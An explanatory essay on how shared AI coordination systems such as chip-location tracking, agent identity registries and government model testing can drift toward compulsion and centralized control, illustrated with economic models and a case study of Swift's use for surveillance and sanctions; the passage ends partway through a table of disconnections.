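# How coordination infrastructure for AI drifts toward centralized control

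## What is coordination infrastructure for AI, and what counts as drift?

In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced software for monitoring large fleets of AI chips. It described the software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for tracking power use, heat and faults. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for emerging cloud providers outside the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software now also helps determine whether the chips are at authorized locations.

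The software, Fleet Intelligence, is an example of coordination infrastructure, meaning shared technical or institutional systems through which separate parties exchange information or agree on actions. AI has acquired several such systems within a few years, because developers, governments and customers depend on information that only one of them has. Many began as voluntary arrangements with a narrow purpose. One worry is that they will become compulsory, serve many purposes and be controlled by a few people. The opposite worry is that advanced AI is too dangerous without strong common institutions, and that suspicion of every shared system will prevent anyone from building them. Judging between these worries requires a definition of drift and a way to distinguish it from ordinary growth.

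### Four kinds of system

The developer of a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, knows much more than any outsider about what the model can do, including whether it would help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Government testing gives officials their own evidence. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department, does this testing. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily, under a framework that the White House finalized in August 2026 but had not published when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

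Agent protocols and identity systems deal with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own, such as making a phone call or buying goods online. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a system as an agent if it works in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. Agents from different makers need common formats, called agent protocols, to connect to tools and to each other. The companies that build agents write most of these protocols, including the Model Context Protocol.

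People who deal with an agent also need to know who answers for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which means confirming the identity of a person or company and then linking it to the agent or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only for legal action. No single body runs such a system. Banks and websites already check their own users, but Chan and colleagues found no comparable arrangement for two agents dealing with each other.

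Chip tracking and verification serve export control. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Location checks help regulators find out where a chip is. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software that the company runs itself, while other proposals involve hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into AI chips that let others verify or restrict how the chips are used. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would legally require location checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026).

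Finally, the leading developers share safety information with one another. A way around one model's safeguards often works on a competitor's model too, and each company sees only the attacks on its own products. The developers run this channel themselves through an industry association.

### Function creep

When a system outgrows its original job, critics call it function creep. Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) was the first paper on the concept itself. It defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

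The change is hard to notice because it usually comes in small steps, and each step makes the next look ordinary. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces an example through Swedish surveillance law. In the early 1970s, Sweden allowed preventive phone-tapping of suspected members of terrorist organizations whom it could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. Official committees in the late 1980s refused to extend the power. When the government did extend it in 2007, it cited the old law as evidence that the new powers were not unprecedented. A change can also escape notice when the technology changes but the rule doesn't. Swedish legislators kept repeating the same mild assessment of phone metadata, even as it went from listing the numbers dialled on a landline to showing a person's movements minute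 by minute.

That second case also illustrates what Koops means by "transformative". A log of calls and a map of someone's movements are different kinds of record, so going from one to the other changes the system's character even if the legal category stays the same. *Function creep and privacy*, a Dutch report, uses a looser definition that misses this distinction. It counts as function creep any addition of new functions to a system built for other purposes, and any linking of data collected for one function to systems with another. A hospital booking system that starts to send appointment reminders has crept by that definition but not by Koops's, since the reminders don't change the system's character.

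Calling a change function creep criticizes it as well as describing it, because the words "proper" and "contestable" presuppose a view of what the system ought to be doing. Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation partly by how openly the change is made. People object to the change itself, and also because nobody has sufficiently acknowledged it as a transformation that needs discussion. Someone who calls a change function creep is therefore demanding a debate, but the label doesn't settle it, and supporters may reasonably call the same change an improvement.

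Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, rejects the idea that creep is an exception. Designers build algorithmic systems so that others can repurpose them, and treating each new use as a surprise suggests that someone had more control over the system than anyone did. Kornweitz also describes a case in which the software did not change. The UN's World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data-analysis company with ties to the intelligence services. Red Crescent workers in Syria raised concerns about their safety because they feared that the government would now see them as suppliers of data to American agencies. The programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data.

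Evidence of drift has to consist of changes that took place. Kornweitz is right that new uses are often foreseeable, and that the mere prospect of one can put people in danger. But if possible uses counted as creep, every database would qualify, and the word would no longer distinguish one system from another. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a scoping review of the literature on Covid-19 surveillance, found 30 sources that raised function creep or the related "mission creep". Their discussion was largely speculative and relied on what had happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such warnings may be sound, but they are forecasts.

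### Three measures of drift

Function creep mainly describes changes in what a system does. But a system can keep doing the same job and still become impossible to refuse or come under one office's control. Drift is a wider term that covers a change in purpose, compulsion or control. Purpose is what people use the system for, compulsion is what they lose by refusing it, and control is how few people can decide how it works and who may use it. Some invented cases show that each can change without the others.

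Five AI developers share a list of prompts that defeat their models' safeguards, so each can repair its own model. They agree unanimously to start giving the police the account details behind each attempt. The list's purpose has changed greatly, from repair to criminal investigation. Any of the five can still leave without penalty, and any further change still requires all five to agree.

A register of AI agents might only confirm that a real company stands behind each agent. If most large websites begin to turn away unregistered agents over two years, a small developer that had ignored the register must join or lose its customers, even though nobody has changed the register's rules or board. The register is then de facto mandatory, meaning that it is optional in law but so costly to refuse that almost nobody does. Chan and colleagues see an advantage in a similar mechanism, in which a certification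 system could warn others not to interact with agents that lack certain safeguards, as browsers already flag websites without a secure connection.

Suppose twelve national institutes jointly test AI models for a fixed set of hazards. Developers take part voluntarily, and the institutes settle disputes by majority vote. After budget cuts, only one institute still has enough computing power, so the other eleven give it their votes, and its director now decides alone. Control has moved to one institute, although the tests are the same and developers are still free not to take part.

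Reid and colleagues sort agent deployments by how much common governance they have: one organization may govern every agent, several may share a set of rules, or there may be no central authority. Concentrated control is not a fault in itself, and it is normal for a company to govern its own agents. The distinction matters when a system that many parties depend on moves from shared rules towards a single decision-maker.

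Counting the people in charge is also too crude a measure if it ignores the checks on them. Naarttijärvi describes "safeguard rollbacks", which weaken the limits on a surveillance power while leaving its aim largely the same. A 2007 Swedish law allowed surveillance only when there were "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit a serious crime. An evaluation found that officials could rarely meet this standard, and in 2015 a looser test of "significant risk" replaced it. The stated purpose was still prevention, but officials had more freedom to act. Such amendments are technical and attract little public interest, so anyone who looks only for new uses of a power can easily miss them.

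### When expansion is legitimate

A system can move on all three measures for good reasons. US car safety standards, for example, are justifiably compulsory. ABC News describes how government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. Manufacturers cannot opt out, but anyone can see who made the rules and on what evidence.

An expansion is legitimate when someone with the authority to do so decides on it openly, when it has a legal basis that covers the new use, and when an independent body can review it. Ameen, Towfiq and colleagues (2026), in *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems*, offer courts a more detailed version for city data systems, in six questions:

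1. What was the original purpose, and what was its legal basis?
2. What is the new purpose, and is it materially different?
3. Is there explicit authority for the new purpose?
4. What limits exist on scope, retention, sharing and access?
5. Which rights are at stake, and which groups are at risk?
6. What independent oversight exists?

Each question comes with the evidence that would answer it, such as a statute, an updated impact assessment or access logs. The test is a proposal drawn from legal doctrine, and Ameen and colleagues do not present it as settled law. It also presupposes a public authority acting under statute. Much AI coordination rests on private agreements, where published terms and a recorded vote of the members would have to substitute for legislation. These are weaker than legislation because outsiders affected by the system have no vote.

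US prescription databases are a hard case because their new use was explicitly authorized. They began as healthcare tools for prescribers, but state laws opened them to law enforcement, and in many places they now function as databases for criminal investigation. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* still treats them as function creep. A legislature can authorize a new use without adequately addressing limits, rights and oversight, and the patients in these databases went to a doctor for treatment. A legal basis is necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. A critic who calls an authorized use creep should still say which of the other conditions it fails.

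European data protection law partly addresses this in advance through purpose limitation, a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. Kornweitz points out that it is not always clear which purposes are incompatible, and that broad police and intelligence mandates can override the rule.

### Five questions for any case

Systems as different as a payment network and a chip tracker become comparable when the same questions apply to each:

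- What were the original terms: the purpose, the freedom to refuse, and the people in charge?
- What changed, and on which of the three measures?
- What triggered the change?
- Who decided on it, and did they do so openly?
- Has anyone reversed it, wholly or in part?

The question of who decided can be hard to answer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported. Such an arrangement may leave no published decision to examine. Asking about reversal helps avoid the assumption that systems move in only one direction. From 2012, Swedish law enforcement agencies could authorize their own access to phone metadata. In 2019, after a judgment by the European Union's top court, that power passed to prosecutors. Naarttijärvi considers this a step in the right direction, though perhaps not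 far enough.

Under its original terms, Fleet Intelligence was optional, customers managed the data, and the software could read information from the chips but not alter how they ran. The clearest change is that one group of customers must now use it. Its purpose has also changed, though less abruptly than it seems. Nvidia's technical description already let customers group chips by physical location, and The Decoder's *nvidia develops location tracking for ai chips* linked the development to US policymakers' demands for action against smuggling. Anyone following the export-control debate could have predicted the new use. Nvidia set the terms both times, and imposed the requirement while Congress was still considering whether to mandate location checks. In early December 2026, the requirement was less than a week old, too recent to judge whether it will last or spread to other customers.

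## Why does an optional system become hard to refuse?

Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for one group of customers by announcing a requirement. A system can also become hard to refuse without a requirement, because of what other users do, what the operator offers or what happens in a crisis. These causes leave different evidence, and a measure that stops one may not affect another.

### Network effects

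A network effect exists when the value of joining a system depends on how many others have joined. In the familiar version, each new member makes membership more valuable, as when a new telephone subscriber gives the others one more person to call. In a less familiar version, outsiders become worse off as others join, while membership itself stays equally good.

Suppose 100 companies can choose whether to join a shared registry. A member gets a benefit worth 80, however many others belong. An outsider gets 100 minus 50 times the share of companies that have joined, so each company that joins makes staying out worse for the rest. At first, joining would leave a company 20 worse off. Outsiders do better than members until 40% have joined, when the two are equal. Past that point, members do better. Once all have joined, everyone gets 80, which is less than the 100 they had before the registry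 existed. But a company that left alone would get only about 50, so nobody leaves.

The 40% mark is a tipping point. Below it, members do better by leaving, so the registry tends to empty; above it, the registry tends to fill. The first 40 companies joined at a loss, perhaps because someone paid them or because they were unusually keen. Every later company joined because that was its better choice at the time.

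Similar arithmetic can describe a system that everyone is glad to have. If members got 80 plus 30 times the share of companies that had joined, joining would be the better choice once that share passed 25%. At full membership every company would have 110, more than it had before the system existed, but a company that refused would lose even more than in the first example. A large loss from refusing is therefore a sign of compulsion, but it doesn't show that the system has harmed its members.

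*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports a real example of the harmful version. The researchers ran experiments with real incentives to estimate what TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students. The standard measure takes other people's use as given and estimates what a person gains by using the platform too. By that measure, the platforms made students better off. When the researchers also counted the harm to people who stay off a platform, the result turned negative, and active users would have preferred the platform not to exist. In the registry example, the standard measure compares 80 with 50, while the fuller one compares 80 with 100. A company's losses from staying out would be commercial, so the size of the effect among students is weak evidence of its size in industry.

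With this kind of network effect, membership should grow slowly at first and then quickly, even if the rules don't change. Low early membership is therefore poor evidence that a system will stay optional. The remedy is to limit what companies can lose by staying out. If a company could never lose more than 20 that way, it would always have at least 80 as an outsider, and joining would never leave it better off. In practice, that means keeping an alternative available, such as a second way to prove one's identity. Members of a harmful system could also agree to leave together, since they would all prefer the original 100, but they would have to organize it.

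### Unravelling

Some systems ask participants to disclose something about themselves, such as a test result or a safety record. Those who refuse can end up at a disadvantage, even if they lose nothing directly, because people read silence as a bad sign. Voluntary disclosure therefore spreads, in a process called unravelling.

In a simple example, ten firms sell products with qualities from 1 to 10, one at each level. Each firm knows its product's quality and can prove it. Buyers pay what they believe a product is worth, and they value any silent firm's product at the average for all the silent firms. If every firm is silent, that average is 5.5. Firms 6 to 10 have products worth more than this, so they disclose. The remaining five average 3, so firms 4 and 5 disclose too, and the average falls again.

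| Step | Silent firms if disclosure is free | Their average | Silent firms if disclosure costs 1 | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 only | 1 | no change | 2 |

When disclosure is free, only the lowest firm stays silent, so others can tell that it is the lowest. If disclosure costs 1, the process stops earlier, because firm 3 would get 3 by disclosing but pay 1 to do so, leaving it with the same 2 it gets by staying silent.

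The cost of disclosure also changes who gains. When disclosure is free, firms 6 to 10 do better than they did when all were silent, and firms 1 to 5 do worse. When it costs 1, firms 4, 5 and 6 choose to disclose even though they would be better off if no firm could. Firm 6, for example, ends up with 5, less than the 5.5 it had when all were silent. It still discloses because, once firms 7 to 10 have done so, it would get only 3.5 by staying silent.

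Two economists worked out the theory independently in the same year. Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that the result does not require competition. A single seller offers boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six" on the label, a rational buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, so the seller does best by giving the true number.

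*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer treats any gap with "extreme skepticism" and the salesman reveals everything. Both results depend on disclosure being honest and inexpensive, and on the audience knowing when information is being withheld.

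### Personal data and the price of silence

In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) applied this reasoning to personal data. An American car insurer offered drivers up to 25% off their premiums if they installed a monitor that recorded their driving time, speed and habits. Careful drivers have a reason to accept, and as more of them do, the insurer has more reason to suspect the people who decline. The discount for joining can then turn into a penalty for refusing.

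Peppet argues against the idea that people are safe as long as they control their own information. People who control their information can disclose it, so others can ask them to. One of Peppet's students learned that another woman was telling every interviewer that she planned to have no children for five years. Employers had not required this, but the student felt pressure to say something similar, because staying silent now seemed to suggest that she planned to have children sooner.

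A biometrics company planned to install thousands of iris scanners in the Mexican city of León to control access to banks, medical centers and public transport. Convicted criminals would have to enroll first, and the company expected other residents to volunteer for the convenience. An executive made the unravelling argument, saying that once masses of people had joined, opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than taking part.

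Much of this evidence concerns the first step. The insurer had enrolled only about 10,000 customers, and the prospect of refusal counting as an admission of bad driving was a forecast. Peppet also reviewed markets in which unravelling had stalled, for several reasons:

- **Cost:** sellers on eBay's car auctions post photographs, which are cheap and easy to check, but disclose less when disclosure costs more.
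- **Ignorance:** an audience draws no conclusion from silence if it doesn't know that the information exists. Restaurants rarely published their health reports before the law required it, apparently because customers did not realize that restaurants had them.
- **Difficulty in judging silence:** before US law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings carried them and fattier ones did not. Shoppers could not tell whether an unlabelled bottle was slightly worse than the labelled ones or much worse.
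- **Norms:** in a study of roughly 3,000 applicants to colleges that had made admission test scores optional, Black and female applicants more often withheld scores that were reasonably good. The researchers suggested that many in these groups regarded the test as unfair.

Peppet doubts that these limits will protect personal data for long. The cost of verified disclosure is falling, and an insurer knows much better than a shopper what a withheld number is likely to mean. Unraveling may therefore expose customers' secrets without exposing the company's.

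### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people draw the conclusions that the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on what the sender had revealed or withheld. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs to check whether senders expected to get away with silence.

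Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Those who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. In the example of the ten firms, if buyers kept valuing every silent firm at 5.5, unravelling would stop after its first step, and firms 1 to 5 would stay silent and be overpaid.

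Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) found a similar shortfall in a labor-market experiment where workers could pay to reveal their productivity. Unravelling was frequent but less common than the theory predicted, and low-productivity workers in particular revealed too little. The results fit a model in which people think only a few steps ahead. A worker near the bottom has to foresee that the best will disclose, then the next best, and so on, while a worker at the top needs to see only that the average is below their own productivity.

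These results weaken the claim that voluntary disclosure must end in full disclosure. They are weaker evidence about a regulator or an insurer, which judges many cases, learns how earlier ones turned out and has staff to interpret silence. Unravelling should go furthest where the audience is expert and the information is easy to verify and compare. Safety test results for AI models only partly fit that description. A developer that never ran a test has nothing to disclose, and outsiders may be unable to distinguish it from one that ran the test and disliked the result. This makes it safer for developers to stay silent, but it also gives them a reason not to run the test.

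Laws can interrupt the process, though the most obvious one, a ban on asking, does little. If employers may not ask about family plans, applicants with a favorable answer can still volunteer it. A ban on disclosing the information is stronger. Bank examiners and banks, for example, may not publicize examination results, because healthy banks would advertise theirs and customers would flee the others. But such a ban is hard to impose on ordinary people's speech, and the parties may find a substitute signal. Peppet considers a ban on using the information the most promising. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers to use genetic information against customers, which removes most of the reward for revealing a good result. Congress considered the law for more than a decade before passing it. A drawback of such bans is that careful drivers, for instance,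 may have to keep subsidizing reckless ones.

### Benefits reserved for members

An operator or a government can reserve a benefit for those who join, and so decide how much others miss out on by refusing. The offer may look like pure gain, since nobody has to accept it and those who decline haven't lost anything yet. Whether they lose something later depends on who pays for the benefit.

An insurer that must collect an average of $1,000 per driver might give monitored drivers 25% off its list price. When nobody has a monitor, the list price is $1,000. When half the drivers have one, the insurer has to raise the list price to about $1,143 to collect the same total, and monitored drivers pay $857. Once everyone has a monitor, the list price is $1,333 and the discounted price is $1,000. The discount is still 25%, but drivers now pay what they paid at the beginning, and anyone who removes the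 monitor pays a third more.

The example assumes that monitoring does not prevent accidents. If it does, the insurer's costs fall and drivers as a group can gain. One customer in Peppet's account welcomed the monitor, saying that being watched led to better driving. Conditional benefits can therefore reward people for something useful while also putting pressure on those who refuse, and that pressure alone doesn't determine whether the benefits are justified.

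A temporary benefit can have permanent effects if a network effect sustains them after the benefit ends. In the registry example, a sponsor could pay early members slightly more than 20 each to cover their loss from joining. The sponsor could stop once the forty-first company had joined. Members would then have 80 and outsiders 79.5, so the remaining companies would join without payment.

Withdrawing the benefit is therefore a rough test of what keeps members in the system. Members who leave were staying for the benefit, and those who remain either value the system itself or find it too hard to leave. While the benefit lasts, it puts the most pressure on the people who need it most, since a poor driver has a harder time turning down a 25% discount than a rich driver does.

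Letting people get the benefit without joining the system removes the pressure to join. A government can offer the same service through another channel, and a legislature can forbid companies to charge people more for refusing. Legislatures can also take the narrower step of limiting what companies do with the data, as some US states have done by restricting car-rental firms' use of satellite tracking to penalize customers. How hard it is to refuse a voluntary system such as the US framework for testing AI models depends in practice on what a developer would lose by declining.

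### The low cost of adding a use

The next mechanism mainly changes what people use a system for, but it also makes the system harder to refuse. Building a shared system is expensive, but once it exists, adding another use may be cheap.

Suppose an identity registry costs $100 million to build, and its founders have one purpose that justifies the expense. Five other agencies could each get $10 million of value from it, which wouldn't justify building a registry even if they combined their budgets for it. Once the registry exists, connecting an agency costs $2 million, so each of the five has a good case for joining. An agency may then join for a purpose that nobody would have accepted as a reason to build the registry, because it only has to justify the cost of connecting.

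The agencies' calculation also leaves out losses to people in the registry, who may dislike each new use, because those losses appear in no agency's budget. If each connection caused these people $9 million of harm, the agency proposing it would still gain $8 million, but the overall result would be a $1 million loss.

Personal devices show how easily data collected for one purpose can be used for another. When Peppet wrote, fitness trackers recorded exercise and sleep but did not report to health insurers. Peppet noted that a customer could easily grant an insurer access in return for a discount. The harder part, collecting the data continuously, had already been done for another reason. The planned scanners in León, which cost roughly $50 to $100 each, would likewise have let a single enrollment serve many purposes.

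An optional system becomes harder to refuse as it is put to more uses. Someone who declines an identity check at one office building loses access to that building. If banks, clinics and buses adopt the same check, declining it shuts that person out of much of ordinary life, even though no single institution has imposed a heavy penalty.

If low cost is driving the change, new uses should come after the main investment, often from organizations that did not found the system. General information, such as identity and location, should attract more new uses than a specialized measurement. Anything that makes the next use expensive again slows the process. Designers can avoid collecting data that the original purpose does not need, or delete it quickly. Lawmakers can require the agency to make a fresh decision for each use, counting the harm to participants as well as its own savings.

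### Crises and the ratchet

The mechanisms above can work over years without a crisis. A crisis can bring about the same change in weeks, because people accept emergency measures they would otherwise resist. How much this adds to drift depends on how much of the change remains afterwards.

Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), attributed the growth of American government in the twentieth century to a series of national crises that eroded the older barriers to it. The theory is named after the ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. According to Econlib's *Government Growth*, the main episodes were the two world wars and the Great Depression. Governments reversed much, but not all, of their wartime expansion when the wars ended, so each episode left government permanently larger. If powers stand at 100 before a crisis, rise to 180 and then fall to 120, the next emergency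 begins from 120.

Emergency powers survive partly because they become part of the law. Wartime powers tended to remain in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, which encouraged further growth of government power in peacetime. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. People also act to keep the powers in place. The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* attributes the tendency of crisis powers to outlast the crisis to opportunists inside and outside government, who have different roles at each phase. Someone who could not get a program adopted in normal times can present it as a response to the emergency.

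Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, point out that Higgs's framework gives weight to ideology and to constraints on government as well as to crises, which he did not treat as sufficient on their own. An emergency will expand the state more where people already expect the state to solve such problems.

Sweden is an awkward case because it stayed out of both world wars and still developed a large government. In a discussion on Econlib (2014), the economist Bryan Caplan was at first impressed by this objection but then used the data to argue against it. He said that Sweden had experienced the crises without fighting in the wars, that its trend changed in the 1930s, and that its government shrank only partway after the Second World War. Another participant objected that many key steps towards bigger government, including the US income tax amendment, came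 just before the First World War.

The second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that government was already growing over the century, so it might have been just as large after a war even if the war had not happened. Showing a ratchet therefore requires comparing its size after the war with an estimate of what it would have been otherwise. The theory also concerns government as a whole, so it gives a reason to look for leftover powers in a particular data system but does not show that they exist.

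Koops lists ratchet effects among the ideas related to function creep. However, a ratchet should show up as a sudden jump followed by an incomplete retreat that leaves a legal provision in place, while easy additions should arrive in small steps. A natural safeguard against a ratchet is a sunset clause, which ends a power or system on a set date unless it is renewed. Supporters must then win a vote to keep the power, instead of merely preventing a vote to end it. The clause helps little if legislators renew the power automatically, or if the emergency has also produced databases and staff that outlast it.

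### Promises to stay voluntary

Founders can try to calm fears that people will be forced to use their system by promising that it will always be optional. They may mean it, but they or their successors will decide later whether to keep the promise, and by then their interests may have changed.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, give two reasons why people keep agreements. A third party, such as a court, may punish those who break them. When there is no third party to do this, a business may keep its word to protect its reputation. They wrote about ordinary market contracts, but the same reasoning applies to a promise about membership.

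Suppose an operator earns 10 a year from its members' trust and could make a one-time gain of 60 by breaking its promise to keep membership voluntary. If breaking the promise would destroy all the trust, the operator's losses would exceed the gain after six years, ignoring interest, so an operator with a long future has good reason to keep its word. But once membership has passed the tipping point and hardly anyone can realistically leave, the operator might lose only 2 a year, and the losses would take 30 years to match the gain. The promise therefore becomes less reliable as the operator stops needing volunteers and members come to depend on the system.

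A company or government that sincerely promises to keep a system optional may later change its mind, because the company acquires new owners or the government faces a threat that its predecessor did not foresee. An ordinary statute offers more protection than a press release, but a later legislature can usually repeal it. Some apparent promises are only descriptions of current terms. Nvidia called Fleet Intelligence "opt-in" at launch, but that did not by itself commit the company to keeping it so.

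If this reasoning is right, operators should tend to abandon such promises after a system is established or when control changes hands, and seldom while they are recruiting members. A promise is stronger when the operator cannot release itself from it. A contract can give members a right to compensation, enforceable in court, or require their consent to any change in the terms. Making it easy to leave also helps. In the example, the operator would then face a loss closer to 10 a year than to 2, even after most companies had joined.

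## How can a network that nobody built for control come to be used for it?

An operator can keep its promises to its members and still lose control of its system if a government can give it orders. The main example is Swift (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication), a cooperative that banks use to send each other payment instructions. Its founding banks wanted something faster and safer than telex, the old network of teleprinters. Governments later used Swift to trace terrorists' money and to cut Iranian and Russian banks off from the network.

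### A shared network to avoid dependence

In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded Swift, according to Swift's *Our story*, and 518 institutions in 22 countries had joined by the time the service started in 1977. Swift carries messages that tell a bank whom to pay and how much, while the money itself moves through other systems.

The founders were partly trying to avoid another bank's control. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, had developed its own messaging system and hoped other banks would adopt it. Its competitors worried about depending on that system and built a shared one instead, according to the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). The founders put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

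A hub is efficient because 100 banks need 4,950 links to connect directly to one another, but only 100 to connect through a common hub. The hub also makes it easier to watch or block payments. A government that wants to isolate a bank can order the company that runs the hub to cut that bank off, instead of having to persuade or force the other 99 to stop dealing with it.

Network effects drove much of Swift's further growth, and a competition case added to its dominance. Swift had refused access to La Poste, the French postal service, arguing that it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that Swift had a monopoly on international payment messages and had to follow an open access model. The ruling protected institutions from exclusion by Swift's members, but it also led more of them to rely on a single network. By about 2000, nearly all major financial institutions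 used Swift.

### Watching the payments

Governments noticed the value of Swift's records before 2001. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked Swift for access to them. Lenny Schrank, a former head of Swift, later recalled that this was when its managers "first began to think the unthinkable", that authorities might want their data. Swift refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company and that investigators should go to the banks. It resisted such pressure for much of the decade.

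After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury served Swift with administrative subpoenas under its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. These are compulsory orders that officials issue themselves, and no judge or grand jury reviewed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Secretly Tracks Global Bank Data*. In *Testimony of Stuart Levey, Under Secretary Terrorism and Financial Intelligence*, Levey, the Treasury official who oversaw the program, cited a 1977 law on emergency economic powers and President Bush's declaration of an emergency over terrorism.

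Swift had to obey the American subpoenas because it kept copies of its data in the United States. As a backup, it stored every message for 124 days at two centers, one there and one in Europe, so American authorities could demand records even of payments between two European banks. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, found in *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) that the subpoenas covered such payments. By then Swift had complied with 64 subpoenas.

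Swift negotiated limits on how the Treasury could use its data. The Treasury received large sets of data, but its analysts could run only targeted searches and had to state how each target was linked to terrorism. Levey testified that Swift's representatives could watch the searches as they happened and stop any of them. Swift (2007) said it had told its board and the central banks that oversee it, but not its members, about the specific requests. Thousands of member banks therefore had no chance to object, though their objections would not have cancelled an American subpoena.

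American newspapers exposed the program in June 2006. That September the Belgian data protection authority found that Swift had broken Belgian privacy law. In November the Working Party concluded that the new use was incompatible with the commercial purpose for which the banks had collected the data, and that Swift's negotiated controls could not replace independent supervision. Swift disputed both opinions and said it was caught between Belgian privacy law and US counterterrorism law. The Belgian prosecutor took no action, and in 2008 the Belgian authority concluded that Swift had respected the law, according to Swift (2010). Even so, the data had been put to a new use that the public did not learn about for more than four years.

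From January 2010 Swift stored messages from its European zone only in Europe and Switzerland, where requests had to go through local legal channels, so the US Treasury now needed European consent to get them. EU governments had already approved an interim agreement on 30 November 2009. Greens/EFA, a political group in the European Parliament, pointed out that this was one day before the Parliament gained a say in the matter. The Parliament rejected the agreement on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, according to Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*.

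The two sides signed a new text on 28 June 2010. Under the *Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010), the Treasury still issues its requests under US law, but Europol, the EU's police agency, must verify that each one is necessary and as narrow as possible. Once Europol has done so, Swift must hand over the data. The Treasury may use the data only against terrorism and its financing, and must delete within five years whatever its searches have not extracted. Independent overseers can block a search. The agreement initially ran for five years and now renews every year unless one side gives notice.

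European authorities also benefited, because they can ask the Treasury to run searches for them. Farrell and Newman conclude that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the surveillance as long as the United States shared the results. The protests of 2006 and the vote of 2010 thus led to tighter rules and gave a second group of governments an interest in keeping the program.

### Cutting banks off

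In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, an American pressure group, accused Swift of helping Iran to finance its nuclear program. On 2 February a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government impose sanctions on Swift. Swift was reluctant to cut off Iranian banks. It had called doing so "a complex situation" with implications for the payments system and for humanitarian payments to Iranians, according to Finextra's *In 'unprecedented' step, Swift cuts off Iranian banks*.

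On 15 March 2012, EU governments adopted *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (Council of the European Union, 2012), which banned financial messaging services to Iranian entities whose assets the EU had frozen. These entities included Iran's central bank (White & Case, *EU expands sanctions against Iran*, 2012). Swift (2012) announced that it had to comply because it was incorporated under Belgian law. Swift can easily disconnect a bank by removing the bank's identification code from its register, after which the bank can no longer send or receive messages.

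The EU reversed the Swift ban in January 2016, when it lifted its sanctions under an agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program. This allowed 23 Iranian banks and the central bank to reconnect, according to Central Banking's *Iranian banks may reconnect to Swift as sanctions lift*. Iran's foreign minister had made ending the ban a top priority in the negotiations.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States and several other governments agreed to remove selected Russian banks from Swift. Three days later, Swift was still waiting to learn which ones, Jones reported in *SWIFT says it is waiting for names of Russian banks to disconnect* (2022). The first list had seven entities, including VTB and the state development corporation VEB.RF, according to the Russian news agency TASS (2022). Swift (2022) gives the dates and legal instruments for that year's disconnections.

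| Disconnection | Legal instrument | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2012 | Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP | Some 30 Iranian banks |
| November 2018 | None cited by Swift | "Certain" Iranian banks |
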